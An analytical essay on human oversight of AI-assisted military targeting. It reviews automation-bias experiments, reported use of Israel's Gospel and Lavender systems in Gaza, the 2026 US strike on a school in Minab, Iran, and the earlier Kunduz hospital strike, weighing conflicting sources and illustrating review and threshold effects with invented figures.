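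The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of identifications when an animated humanoid disagreed with them and 65.1% when a machine displayed its answer in a text box. Making targeting software look less human would therefore probably do little to reduce such reversals. People's confidence in their own answers mattered more. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100 beforehand, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

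Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI. The participants never learned whether their answers had been right, and the image gave them no way to check. Someone who half-remembers a symbol and believes that the robot is good at the task may reasonably defer to it. But a robot that contradicts a person half the time could be either much better than that person or not very good at the task, and few participants seem to have considered the second possibility.

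The results differ less from those at West Point than they appear to. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed, so their results should be compared with the rough estimates of one in ten for cadets and one in three for the public. The rest of the gap may exist because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the drone pilots had only a fading memory. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was not a model of real targeting procedures. Still, an officer who sees only a score for the warehouse is in much the same position as the drone pilots, while one who can open the photographs is closer to the cadets' position.

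### Soldiers and officers

Evidence from serving personnel points towards too little trust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested a replica of a military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. According to a reader's summary in the comments on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second gave participants more of the data behind each recommendation. The same reader says that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, a bias unrelated to software.

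The size of the sample and the realistic display make this the most relevant experiment for targeting. But calling the result "aversion" assumes that the AI deserved as much trust as the analyst. An officer who hesitates over a machine's recommendation when many civilians are nearby may just be taking the precautions the law requires. Participants also know that researchers will look at their answers, and they have no commander waiting for the next target. Carnegie Endowment (2026), which appears to be one of the researchers' own accounts of the work, describes it as a single study with clear limitations and calls for more attention to the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

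More senior officers also express caution. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary systems with varying features so that the researcher can see which features change their opinions. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. In *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), service members doubted the merits of working in teams with machines in a hypothetical war against an enemy of similar strength.

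Both of Lushenko's findings concern what people say about AI. An officer who answers a questionnaire by describing strict conditions for trusting a system may still accept its two-hundredth nomination of the day without checking whether those conditions are met. The artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" had also been sceptical at first.

Australian research raises the possibility that a machine's advice sometimes makes no difference. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battles, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. They wanted to test the assumption that such labels reduce errors and improve ethical choices, for which *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* finds little empirical evidence. The Australian Army Research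 Centre points out that optimists and pessimists both assume soldiers will pay attention to such tools. Its article on the experiments suggests that the tools may have little or no discernible effect. If so, soldiers would go on deciding as they had before, despite the money spent on the software and public concern about it.

### How many wrong targets get through?

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Three reviewers each examine the whole list. For simplicity, each approves all 900 correct targets.

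The first works independently from her own photographs and reports, and catches 80 of the 100 wrong targets. The second has the same material but defers to the software and catches only 40. The third is as careful as the first, but checks every nomination against the database that the software used. If that database still lists a depot that closed years ago, his check will wrongly confirm the nomination. If 70 of the 100 errors come from the database, he catches none of those and 80% of the other 30, or 24 in total.

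| Reviewer | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Deferential | 40 | 60 | 6.3% |
| Careful, but with the same database | 24 | 76 | 7.8% |

The third reviewer shows no automation bias and still does worst. He falls behind the deferential one once more than half of the errors come from the database. If all the errors came from it, he would catch none. Training him to be more sceptical of the software would not help, because everything he can consult confirms its output.

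A second approval has the same weakness. If two reviewers each independently catch 80% of 100 wrong targets, only four get past both. If two careful reviewers both rely on the faulty database, about 71 do. An approval chain with an analyst, a lawyer and a commander may therefore provide little more protection than a single reviewer if all three use the same database.

Judging a reviewer requires counting the correct targets they reject as well as the errors they catch. Someone who rejected all 1,000 nominations would catch every error but also prevent every correct strike. If the independent reviewer turned down a tenth of the correct targets, the force would lose 90 of them. Whether stopping 80 wrong strikes justifies that loss depends on what the targets are and who lives nearby.

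Rejection rates alone are also hard to interpret. The three reviewers reject 8%, 4% and 2.4% of the list. If a headquarters saw its rate fall from 8% to 4%, the software might have improved or the staff might have stopped checking. The headquarters could find out which by adding known false nominations to the list in an exercise. Some of these would have to contradict the database, or the third reviewer would appear to be as good as the first.

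People who review a machine's list of options cannot correct for what is missing from it. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from classic automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine ranks highest. The article attributes the missing options to institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty, and warns that better software will not fix this.

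### Judging before seeing the advice

One common proposal is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's advice. They then have a view to defend, and the record shows how often they abandon it.

The experiments give little reason to rely solely on having people answer before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues had everyone answer first, and participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. The cadets also answered first and mostly held firm. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice at the start, so neither can show whether deference would have been even higher if people had not answered first.

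In targeting, an analyst often looks at a warehouse only because the software has nominated it, so knowing that it is on the list is already a form of advice. A headquarters could avoid this by mixing nominated buildings with ordinary ones and hiding the scores until the analyst had described each building. This would give the analyst a real chance to disagree, but would take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

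### Forced verification

Another approach is to make people check before they can approve a recommendation. The system might block approval until the officer opens the latest photograph or writes a sentence on what else the building could be. Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, and Ji mentions them among designs meant to make users think harder about a recommendation.

The evidence for this approach comes mainly from outside the armed forces. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically about the output and verify it independently. This finding fits the contrast between the cadets, who could check the output, and the drone pilots, who could not.

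Officers have to verify targets against a separate source, or they repeat the third reviewer's mistake. Verification can also become perfunctory. An officer with 200 targets to approve may open each photograph for a second and paste the same sentence into every box, and the record would still show 200 completed checks. If officers had to check a random sample of targets against a source outside the database, those checks would take longer per target but would be harder to fake.

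### Training

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI. It urges states to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits, partly to reduce automation bias.

The evidence that training works is encouraging but indirect. Cadets with military training followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but the training was not randomly assigned. The survey of 9,000 adults suggests that a brief introduction to AI could increase reliance on it. A short course explaining what a neural network is may help less than a week of practice in which officers see the system fail on snow, decoys or an outdated map. Researchers could check this fairly cheaply by giving half of a class the practice and then testing the whole class.

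Kahn and colleagues argue that automation bias and algorithm aversion probably need different remedies, so training against one may not reduce the other. Their own figures on aversion are weak evidence for this, but the point is sensible. A course that shows officers only the system's failures could teach them to ignore it when it is right.

### Explanations

Explaining the machine's recommendations is the measure best supported by evidence from serving personnel. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced algorithm aversion, and *Black Box Warfare* reports that they also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. According to the Carnegie Endowment account, more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups.

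That is evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept a machine's advice, which helps only when the advice is right. The review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. An analyst can question a line such as "night-time lorry traffic: high", but a long list of weighted factors may persuade a tired officer simply because it looks thorough.

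The most useful explanation would point the officer to evidence from outside the system, such as a dated photograph or a named report. Without that evidence, an explanation can describe the software's reasoning accurately and still mislead. If the database wrongly lists the warehouse as a depot, for example, an accurate explanation would cite that listing as the reason for the nomination.

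## How much did Israeli officers decide when they used Gospel and Lavender?

Outsiders know how officers used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza only from the Israeli army's statements and the testimony of people who served in it, and these conflict. The army says the systems are research aids for analysts, who verify every target. Some officers say that, for part of the war, they checked only whether a listed person was a man. Practice probably varied by unit and by week. People made a few general decisions in advance for thousands of cases, and these had the widest effect.

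### What the three programs reportedly do

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes physical targets such as buildings, tunnels and rocket launchers. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, gives the fullest account of how it works. Gospel combines the results of hundreds of prediction programs that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. One program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide digging around buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank".

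Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day. That is 730 times the earlier rate. In November 2023 the army announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

Lavender assesses people. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, made it public, drawing on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said the software learns from data on known members of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then looks for the same characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score, as can frequently changing phones or addresses.

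The learning method affects who gets a high score by mistake. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, identify it as "positive-unlabeled learning", although the army has not confirmed this. Engineers using this method have examples of known members and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. They have no confirmed civilians for the software to learn from, so the scores depend on the list of known members. One of +972's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the list included civil defence workers. Software trained on such a list would also give high scores to people who merely communicate as rescue workers do.

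The program "Where's Daddy?" tracks listed people and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. According to +972's sources, the army preferred to strike people at home because they were easier to locate there. One officer said he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The sources also said bombs sometimes hit a house after the target had left, because nobody had checked again.

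### What the army confirms and denies

In a statement from June 2024, updated in October 2026, Israel's armed forces (IDF, 2024) confirm that their analysts use Gospel and Lavender. They say that Gospel suggests objects that are more likely to have a military affiliation for an analyst to investigate. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and a separate operational commander decides whether to strike. They describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and say that analysts may not treat someone as a target just because that person is in it.

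In an earlier reply to The Guardian, the IDF went further and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. That denial is hard to reconcile with footage +972 obtained of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The speaker, identified as "Col. Yoav", headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described software that detects "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The Guardian's *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI* (2024) quotes a similar description from a video about the unit's technology.

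The link between that software and Lavender is an inference, though a strong one. The army's description of Lavender could still be literally true if one program calculates the scores and Lavender only stores them. Colonel Yoav also said, as the army does, that people make the final decisions.

Neither army statement mentions "Where's Daddy?", although the reply to The Guardian rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. The statements also don't give the number of proposals that analysts rejected or the time they spent on each. They describe procedures, but a unit under pressure can neglect procedures that are still officially in force. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy. It adds that nobody can fully test the reported claims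 without access to the systems. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the army does not appear to dispute the scale of target production.

### The disputed figures

| | +972 Magazine's sources | Dwoskin's sources | The army |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whom Lavender listed | As many as 37,000 | No total | Denies that a kill list exists |
| Share listed wrongly | About 10% | No rate for Lavender | Gives no rate; says its tools reduce errors |
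| Review of each name | About 20 seconds for a junior member | Three minutes to five hours, but sometimes no corroboration | An independent examination of every target |
| Civilian deaths permitted per junior member | 15 or 20, and five for a time | About 15 | No fixed number; a separate assessment for each strike |

The figure of 37,000 is the peak number of people on the list, not the number Israel attacked. In *NAZA*, a September 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, one participant says that Lavender flagged up to 70,000 phone numbers, according to UA.News' *NAZA premieres in Venice with Israeli military testimony*. Both figures may be right, since one person can have several phones.

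Lavender's error rate is uncertain. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had correctly identified about 90% of them. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone would put the true error rate anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people listed by mistake on a list of 37,000. The staff were also checking for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's police and civil services as well as its armed wing, so a police officer with no military role might have counted as a correct match.

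### Did officers spend 20 seconds on each name?

A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval. He said that staff at first checked whether Lavender had made a mistake, but later relied on it and confirmed only that the target was a man, sometimes by listening to a voice. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman's name was probably an error. An assessment of harm to civilians followed this check.

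This check could not detect what B. considered the most common mistake. A militant would give his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, who passed the check because he was male.

In a footnote to their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect" and say that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Their only source is Dwoskin, whose findings support only part of that assessment. Dwoskin reports that vetting a target from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds cannot have been the rule everywhere. But the same investigation includes testimony that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. It also reports that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating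 Lavender's predictions.

Those sources say that analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender before the war, and that the army cut this to one when the war began. A person familiar with the work thought halving the requirement was acceptable in wartime, and objected only that "sometimes they cut all the work".

The second half of Kahn and colleagues' assessment is much better supported, and +972's sources agree with it. It is also consistent with the reports of quick review, since commanders can accept a given error rate and therefore tell officers not to spend long on each name. +972 reports that the army did this because of the sample's result.

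The testimony doesn't establish how many names received so little attention. +972 reports that blanket approval to use Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. But one of its sources, E., said that the mass bombing of junior members took place only in the first week or two. Another source, A., recalled the permissive limits on civilian deaths lasting for most of his service. These accounts may all be accurate, since officers in different rooms could have seen different things.

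The target centre had enough staff to review each name for longer than a few seconds. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers worked there around the clock. If 100 of them had reviewed Lavender's 37,000 names for 12 hours a day, they would have needed about a day and a half to spend three minutes on each name, or 31 days to spend an hour on each. A month is a long wait in a war, but the calculation suggests that commanders chose a pace, which determined how long officers spent on each name.

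### Moving the threshold

B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Invented numbers can show what such a change does. Suppose that software scores 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 belong to an armed group:

| Threshold | People listed | Members | False matches | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 5% |
| 80 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 400 | 10% |
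| 70 | 6,000 | 4,400 | 1,600 | 27% |
| 60 | 10,000 | 4,700 | 5,300 | 53% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 800 members and 1,200 non-members to the list. Most people on the longer list are still members. The additional errors come from someone's decision to act on lower scores, since the software scores people as accurately as before.

An error rate therefore applies only to the threshold used to measure it. If Israeli staff drew their sample from names above the usual threshold, the 10% figure would understate the error rate on days when officers lowered the threshold. +972 does not report which threshold the sample used.

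In the same example, a proper review could remove far more errors than a check for sex alone. If 100 of the 1,600 false matches at a threshold of 70 are women, checking only for sex leaves 1,500 men who do not belong to the group. A reviewer with independent evidence who catches 80% of the errors would leave 320 false matches, fewer than the 400 on the unreviewed list at a threshold of 80. A low threshold is less dangerous if people examine the names, but the officers complain that the threshold and the review both became weaker at the same time.

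Changing the definition of a member has a similar effect but is harder to see in the figures. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to list police officers and civil defence personnel. Suppose 600 of the 3,600 "members" at a threshold of 80 are civilians of this kind. The measured error rate would still be 10%, because they meet the definition, but 1,000 of the 4,000 people on the list, or 25%, would not be fighters.

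### A fixed number of civilian deaths

People also decided how many civilians a strike could kill. +972's sources said that the limit for a junior member was 15 or 20 in the first weeks, and that officers applied it without weighing the particular target's importance against the expected harm. A former legal adviser to the army told Dwoskin that in 2014 the accepted figure had been one civilian for a high-level target. According to Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026), The New York Times found that the army limited civilian deaths to 20 per strike and 500 a day, but lifted the daily limit within days. The army says that it assesses proportionality separately for each strike and never by category.

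A change to such a limit can matter more than anything an individual reviewer does. Over 1,000 strikes, a limit of 15 permits up to 15,000 civilian deaths, and a limit of five permits up to 5,000. The real toll would be lower wherever fewer people were at home. But the limit did restrain officers. B. said that when it fell to five, attacking became very difficult, because they could not strike a house if the whole family was home. The limit later rose again.

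The limit and the threshold also compound each other. Killing someone the software listed by mistake brings no military advantage, so no civilian death can be proportionate to it. In the invented example, a threshold of 80 produces 400 false matches, and with a limit of 15, strikes on them could kill those 400 people and up to 6,000 others nearby.

Software could also estimate who was at home. One soldier told Dwoskin that his unit used such a program in a bombing campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided that by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the answer was 25% or less, the program marked the building green, and the unit could pass it to a commander for a decision.

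In a district of 10,000 residents with 2,000 active phones, the program would show 20% and mark every building green. If another 1,000 people were there without active phones, because they were children or their batteries were flat, the true figure would be 30% and the buildings should not be green. Even a correct average reveals little about any one building, because families who stay may gather in a few of them. The soldier thought that phoning residents would have been slower but more accurate. Știrile ProTV's *Sistemele secrete folosite de Israel în uciderea în masă a civililor* reports that *NAZA* includes testimony about the destruction of neighbourhoods where the army estimated that up to 25% of residents were still at home. That fits the same rule but does not prove that the same software was involved.

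### How much does the 2026 testimony add?

*NAZA* presents 24 military insiders, all anonymous. Abraham says that more than 100 confidential sources contributed and that several people corroborated each key claim. The film makes it less likely that a few disgruntled officers invented the story. But it builds on earlier reporting by Abraham and others, according to The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*, so it is not a fully independent check. The army rejects the film's claims, and its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the film a "deliberate distortion of reality", according to The Free Press Journal's *NAZA Documentary Backlash*.

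Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarizes interviews by another journalist, Yaniv Kubovich of the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, that put more of the blame on people. One veteran said that reservists who had never served in intelligence sat in the Targeting Directorate looking for minor targets and marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. Some of those people were fighters, the veteran said, but unimportant ones. If this is accurate, the army could loosen its definition of a target without Lavender, and software mainly let it apply the looser definition to many more people.

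### Which judgments did people still make?

According to the army, analysts could see the sources behind a suggestion, consult others and reject it, and a different officer then decided on the strike. If analysts worked this way, the tools amplified their judgment. Dwoskin's investigation supports part of this account, since it found that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. Senior commanders had less information, because the reports they received did not distinguish findings by algorithms from findings by people. A former senior official doubted that even the person preparing a report always knew the difference.

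+972 describes a clear case of a machine replacing human judgment. It reports that officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had selected someone, and that superiors essentially asked them to treat its output as an order. On that account, the officers' work fails all four tests: evidence, reasons, time and refusal.

Dwoskin's sources describe something in between. An analyst who was required to have one piece of human intelligence had at least some evidence from outside the software. Other checks relied on the same database that had produced the nomination, so they only looked independent. Soldiers used facial recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with images in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but they showed only that the man in the house was the man on the list. Some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming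 that he was still an active member.

B. defended Lavender by saying that everyone in the room had lost people on October 7, and that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The argument has some force, because other officers described the mood as vengeful, and a grieving analyst may judge badly. But Lavender's score estimated only whether a man was a militant. It could not correct for vengeance when people chose the score threshold or how many of his relatives could be killed with him.

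By every account, people still made those choices. Experts who spoke to +972 Magazine for a follow-up article in April 2024 said that the destruction resulted from human decisions and that it was misleading to imagine weapons acting on their own. Lavender may have given the judgment of senior commanders more influence. They had a measured error rate, which few commanders have had for lists compiled by hand, and they could make a list longer or shorter by changing one number. They decided how many mistakes to accept, but where the quick checks applied, nobody then judged whether a particular man had been listed by mistake.

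The Haaretz testimony also covers a strike in which people did consider the particular case. On 31 October 2023, Israel bombed the Jabalia refugee camp to kill the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari. Officers knew he was in a tunnel under one of several large, occupied buildings, but not which one, so they decided to bring down all of them. They expected about 100 people to be killed or wounded and referred the decision to the chief of staff. One of the veterans later put the death toll at around 250. More time to verify the target might have improved the estimate, but it would not have made those who approved the strike less willing to accept the deaths they expected.

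## What went wrong in the strike on the school at Minab?

The Israeli officers who approved the Jabalia strike expected to kill civilians, but the American commanders who approved a target in Minab, a town in southern Iran, apparently believed it was a military site. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the town's Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An American database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military, although a barrier had separated the school from the neighbouring base for about a decade. People made that mistake and missed several chances to correct it, but AI's role is less certain. The Maven Smart System helped staff prepare a very long list of targets quickly, and some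 staff reportedly trusted it to catch such errors.

The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation syndicated in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in a Pentagon inquiry that was still unreleased when the article appeared on 21 September. These officials have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but they withheld some of it, and outsiders can't yet check whether they divide the blame fairly.

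### An outdated record

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to CNN reporting summarized in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An image from December 2025 showed many people apparently playing in the yard, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency, which cited CNN. The school was also easy to find online, Reuters found in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, carried by The Business Standard.

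One American analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool wasn't linked to the database staff use to develop targets. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times and nobody updated its entry. According to The Decoder's headline, the analyst's note identified a school, but Bloomberg mentions only remarks about modifications. The difference matters because a targeting officer could read a new wall as a sign of a better-guarded base.

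The age of the imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake either. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. If they used it in early 2026, it dated from about 2019, when the painted walls and the pitch already existed. Either the imagery was not detailed enough to show them, or the people who looked at it did not recognize a school.

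### The rush to the first day

In the final days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, and gave high priority to the Guard's naval division. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Over the first two weeks, the United States and Israel together attacked more than 1,000 targets a day, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026), a newsletter from a group that monitors the American government.

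Analysts could not update every record in time, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile or especially threatening targets. Fixed sites like the one in Minab stayed largely unverified, according to CNN reporting cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). These priorities made military sense, but a building's use can change, and an outdated record may then give the correct location of a building that is no longer a valid target.

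Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems flagged some Iranian entries as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The alerts covered entries in both the older targeting database and the AI-powered system the Pentagon is building to replace it. As the sources describe them, the alerts identified old records but did not show whether those records were wrong.

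Staff entered the Minab record into Maven along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. It is still unknown how much the software's ranking and planners' choices each contributed to the recommendation of Minab.

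A civilian-harm team could have provided a separate check. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The Pentagon expanded them after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut them by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team fell from ten to one. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the command restored a few positions for the Iran operations. Review by the team had become routine, though it was not compulsory. No team member reviewed the Minab target, partly because of the cuts and partly because leaders chose not to involve the team in planning.

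Former military officials and other sources told Semafor that people normally review planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). If reviewers doubt a target, they can have computer-vision software compare satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested this check for the Minab target. Reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it.

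When the missiles hit, the school's staff were sending pupils home because the war had begun. An injured teacher said the second missile came less than a minute after the first.

### How many people died?

Early counts were unreliable because rescuers at first could not identify about 40% of the bodies. Airwars (2026) has since compiled a list of names and compared it with a count by the prosecutor of Minab County. The higher figures come from Iranian state media, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), and from early press reports such as one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

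| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026 | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157, all named | 123 |
| Iranian state media | 182 (168 children and 14 teachers) | 168 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March 2026 | At least 175 | "Scores" |

Reports have given 168 both as the total and as the number of children. The prosecutor gave it as the earlier total when lowering the count to 156, so the state media figure of 182 may result from confusing the two.

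A death toll of just over 150 is well supported. Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the prosecutor's 156 names, and the prosecutor, as an Iranian official, had little to gain from reducing the toll. The prosecutor's list includes 73 boys and 47 girls, and the school taught both, with boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. A journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* had doubted the early tolls because they came only from the Iranian government, and had asked what 65 boys would be doing in a girls' school.

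### Bad data, misplaced trust or a bad process?

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error, not new technology, had probably caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources agreed, and blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. This is the best-supported explanation of how the school got onto the list, because the later CNN and Bloomberg reports also trace the mistake to an outdated record.

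Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. An internet search could have prevented the disaster. But Albergotti is comparing the actual staff with software that somebody has told to look for schools. The staff had Maven, which included a language model, and still sent missiles to the school, perhaps because nobody asked the software the right question.

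The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a larger role for the software. They said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why. If the officials are right, those people made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

That account is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the targeting systems did carry warnings. The alerts may not have appeared on Maven users' screens, or commanders may have seen them while the staff below did not. Alerts may also have been so common on old records that nobody stopped for any one of them. Better software could make missing alerts appear, but a commander could still override them.

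Palantir told Bloomberg that neither the data in Maven nor the job of spotting faulty intelligence is its responsibility, and that nothing shows its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir's denial and the officials' complaint can therefore both be true, because Maven may have worked as the contract specified while its users relied on it for a check that it did not perform.

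Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that blaming the technology would be a mistake. She accepts that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster, makes results look more certain than they are and invites automation bias. She sees these risks as reasons to design the whole decision process carefully, which the Pentagon had begun to do. In 2022 it adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm, then hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Hegseth it scrapped the policies and eliminated the jobs.

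Crootof also disputes the idea that protecting civilians makes a force less effective. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. They also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This correlation does not prove that protecting civilians made the missions more successful, since better intelligence could have both reduced harm and increased success.

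Of these explanations, Crootof's covers the most, because it can account for the unlinked tool, the ignored alerts and the missing reviewers. Crootof also proposed it before the reports of ignored alerts and overreliance on Maven, which both fit it. Its weakness is that almost any accident can count as evidence of a bad process. One part can be tested. If the civilian-harm teams worked, commands should have misidentified fewer targets while they had the teams than after they lost them.

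An Al Jazeera analysis points out that the school had been clearly separate from the base for at least ten years, and on that basis raises the possibility that American forces hit it on purpose. The separation shows that they could have known what the building was, but not that the people who approved the target did know. The uncorrected record is a simpler explanation.

### Would a different process have stopped the strike?

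More time would have helped if analysts had used it to check the fixed sites against new pictures. Without that check, it might have changed nothing, because the same database would only have confirmed the error. If, for example, 500 of the 1,000 records had needed checking and each had taken two hours, 50 analysts working ten hours a day could have finished in two days.

Even if a two-day delay would have lost the element of surprise, commanders could have kept the date and left unchecked buildings off the first day's list. According to NDTV, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the office of the Pentagon's general counsel, finds haste over planned targets harder to excuse than haste in active combat when a country starts the operation by choice.

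If the analyst's tool had been linked to the targeting database, the 2019 note would have appeared beside the entry for Minab. That would probably have stopped the strike if the note called the building a school and the system blocked the target until someone responded. A remark about new walls, shown among many others, would have been much easier to ignore.

Acting on the alerts looks like the surest remedy, and it needed no new technology. A rule could have kept any record with an overdue review off strike lists. Reviewing the Minab record would have required a recent image, and the one from December 2025 showed people in the yard. Even a reviewer who could not tell they were children would have had a reason to find out more.

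The officials who described the inquiry were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site. A review team would at least have started by asking who used the surrounding buildings, which might have led it to sources outside the database. A team of ten working 12-hour days for a week would have had about 50 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. One person would have had about five, which may still be enough to search for a school that has a website.

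Without Maven, staff would still have worked from the same wrong record, but they might have produced a shorter target list. The Guard's navy was a priority, but CNN's sources counted the Minab site among the "low-level" targets, and staff working by hand might have left it for later. If so, Maven contributed to the deaths without malfunctioning, because it made an opening attack of this size practical. This is speculative, since the Pentagon planned large air campaigns long before it had Maven.

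### The hospital at Kunduz

In October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. It was on the American no-strike list, but Central Command's investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without it. The crew sent the building's coordinates to its headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched a protected site.

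Nobody has blamed AI for the Kunduz strike, so correct information can fail to reach the people who need it even when software isn't the cause. Crootof also sees confirmation bias in the strike, because the operators took ambiguous signs as evidence that they had found their target.

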